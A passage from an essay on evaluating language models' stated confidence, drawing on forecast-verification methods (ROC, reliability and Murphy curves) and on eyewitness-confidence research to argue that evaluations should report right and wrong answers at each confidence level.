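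The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation. The model that predicted growth best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when they kept only the quarters of very low growth. When they kept only the quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation worse for the current quarter than for a year ahead, which makes little sense.

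Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the everyday example of a supermarket whose sales forecasts are always above zero. A manager who checks only the items that sold nothing will always find the forecasts too high. Tichy advises evaluators to group items by forecast rather than by actual sales, and to tell forecasters this in advance so that nobody gains by exaggerating.

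The objection applies fully to a miss rate reported alone. A model that flags every answer has a miss rate of zero, so a developer judged only on missed errors could get a perfect score by making the model flag everything. The false-alarm rate shows the problem, because that model also flags 100% of its right answers. The two rates together cover every answer, which fits Lerch and colleagues' own remedy of using all the cases.

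A model that flags a random 30% of its answers misses 70% of its errors and flags 30% of its right answers. With random flagging, the two rates add up to 100% whatever share the model flags, so 100% is the baseline. They add up to 76% for the mixed model, 60% for the exact model and 50% in the flagging example.

But evaluators should not reduce the pair to that sum. For a calibrated model, the sum is lowest when the model flags every answer whose chance of being right is below its overall accuracy. The abstention score that Zong and colleagues used is one minus this sum, so it is highest at the same threshold. A calibrated model that is right 75% of the time would therefore get its best score with a threshold of 75%, even if a user needs every unflagged answer to be at least 90% likely to be right.

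The dilemma is also worse when outcomes are hard to predict. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster scored better than its competitors even among extreme cases when the predictable part of the outcome was large enough. A language model's stated confidence often predicts correctness poorly, so studies that look only at its wrong answers are vulnerable to this problem.

### Eyewitness confidence

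Eyewitness researchers have already debated which analysis suits which audience. Mickes (2015), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, assigned the first analysis to policy makers and the second to judges and jurors.

Mickes argued that policy makers should compare ROC curves when they choose between procedures, such as ways for police to present suspects to a witness. For each level of confidence, an ROC curve plots the share of guilty suspects that witnesses identify with at least that confidence against the same share for innocent suspects. If one procedure's curve is higher, police can choose a confidence level at which that procedure gives both more correct identifications and fewer false ones.

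Jurors each have one identification to judge and cannot change how the police obtained it. For jurors, Mickes recommended plotting the accuracy of identifications at each level of confidence. This is the same measure as accuracy given confidence.

The two analyses can lead to different conclusions. In an experiment by Palmer and colleagues, people saw a stranger for either five or 90 seconds and later tried to pick that person out of a lineup. The ROC curve was lower after the short view, though the difference was only borderline significant. Highly confident identifications were about equally accurate in both groups, because people who had seen the stranger briefly were less often highly confident. An expert witness who considered only the ROC curves might therefore tell a jury to distrust anyone who had only a brief look, including eyewitnesses who were highly confident.

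It did not carry over in Mickes's own experiment with 500 students, which compared a six-person lineup with a *showup*, where the witness sees only one person. The lineup had the higher ROC curve, and highly confident identifications were also less accurate in the showup. Mickes suggests that people may not realise how difficult a showup is. A language model could likewise lower its confidence for a kind of difficulty it can detect but not for another.

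Policy makers should still care about the ROC curve even when two procedures are equally accurate at high confidence. Mickes imagines two procedures whose confident identifications are both 90% accurate. If the first yields 300 such identifications per 1,000 witnesses and the second yields 150, police should use the first. A company choosing between two ways of measuring a model's confidence faces the same choice, since the better one lets it accept more answers at the same error rate.

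Many researchers had compared lineup procedures by the *diagnosticity ratio*, which divides the share of guilty suspects identified by the share of innocent suspects identified. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) shows that a single ratio is a poor summary, because a procedure can look better merely because its witnesses were more cautious. In one set of data, the ratio was 45 for the most confident identifications and 9 for all identifications together. The report also found that the uncertainty bands around the curves for two kinds of lineup overlapped substantially, even with about 600 participants.

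Wixted and Mickes (2015) went further and argued that the probability of guilt after an identification is irrelevant to how well a lineup procedure separates the guilty from the innocent. Critics disagreed, and Wixted and Mickes (2018) described ROC analysis as controversial and influential.

Mickes's division of labour is sound, but the juror's figure depends on the share of police suspects who are guilty, which experiments do not measure. In the showup, witnesses with over 90% confidence identified 49% of the guilty suspects and 10% of the innocent ones. Half the suspects in such experiments are guilty, so these identifications would be right 83% of the time. If only a fifth of police suspects were guilty, identifications made at the same rates would be right 55% of the time. Mickes notes that unequal base rates complicate the analysis. A user who relies on a benchmark's reliability diagram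 has the same problem whenever their own questions are harder than the benchmark's.

### What an evaluation should report

The most useful thing an evaluation can publish is a table of the number of right and wrong answers at each level of stated confidence. Users can calculate accuracy from the rows, and auditors can calculate miss and false-alarm rates from the columns. The table is also small. In Brown's example, a forecaster uses 13 probability values for a yes-or-no event, which gives 26 cells. Only 25 numbers are needed to work out every cell's share of the total, since the shares add up to one.

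Evaluators should give a separate table for each kind of question, because a change in the kind of error makes flag rates fail on new questions. They should state how they chose the questions, especially if they removed any that models had answered correctly. If the model could abstain, they should also collect and grade its withheld guesses, because calculating either flag rate requires them.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) propose a "triptych" of diagrams in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. A reliability curve shows calibration, an ROC curve shows discrimination, and a *Murphy curve* shows the loss that people with different decision thresholds would incur by using the forecasts. They draw the reliability curve by isotonic regression, which avoids choosing bins, and add a band showing how far a calibrated forecaster's curve might stray by chance.

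The Murphy curve, the least familiar of the three, shows the average penalty for a user who accepts answers with a stated confidence above $\theta$, for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The penalty is $2\theta$ for each wrong answer accepted and $2(1-\theta)$ for each right answer deferred. These penalties have the same ratio as the avoidable losses under the earlier rule, so each user can read the curve at their own threshold. A model whose curve is lower everywhere is better for every user. The area under the curve is the Brier score.

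At a threshold of 80%, the mixed model accepts eight wrong answers and defers 33 right ones per 100 questions. Its average charge is 0.08 × 1.6 + 0.33 × 0.4 = 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the exact model. Recalibrating the mixed model lowers its curve only at thresholds of 60–66% and 84–90%, so the Brier score falls only from 0.183 to 0.179.

Murphy curves can also cross, and then no single ranking of forecasts is right for every user. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of solar flares from several agencies. One forecast was better than another for users with thresholds below about 30%, and worse for those with thresholds above 50%.

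The ROC curve is the diagram to use for auditing missed errors. If the event being forecast is a right answer, the horizontal axis shows the share of wrong answers accepted (the miss rate), and the vertical axis shows the share of right answers accepted (one minus the false-alarm rate). The curve does not normally show which threshold produced each point, so evaluators should label a few points with their stated confidence, such as 80%, 90% and 95%. An auditor can then find the miss rate for the threshold in use.
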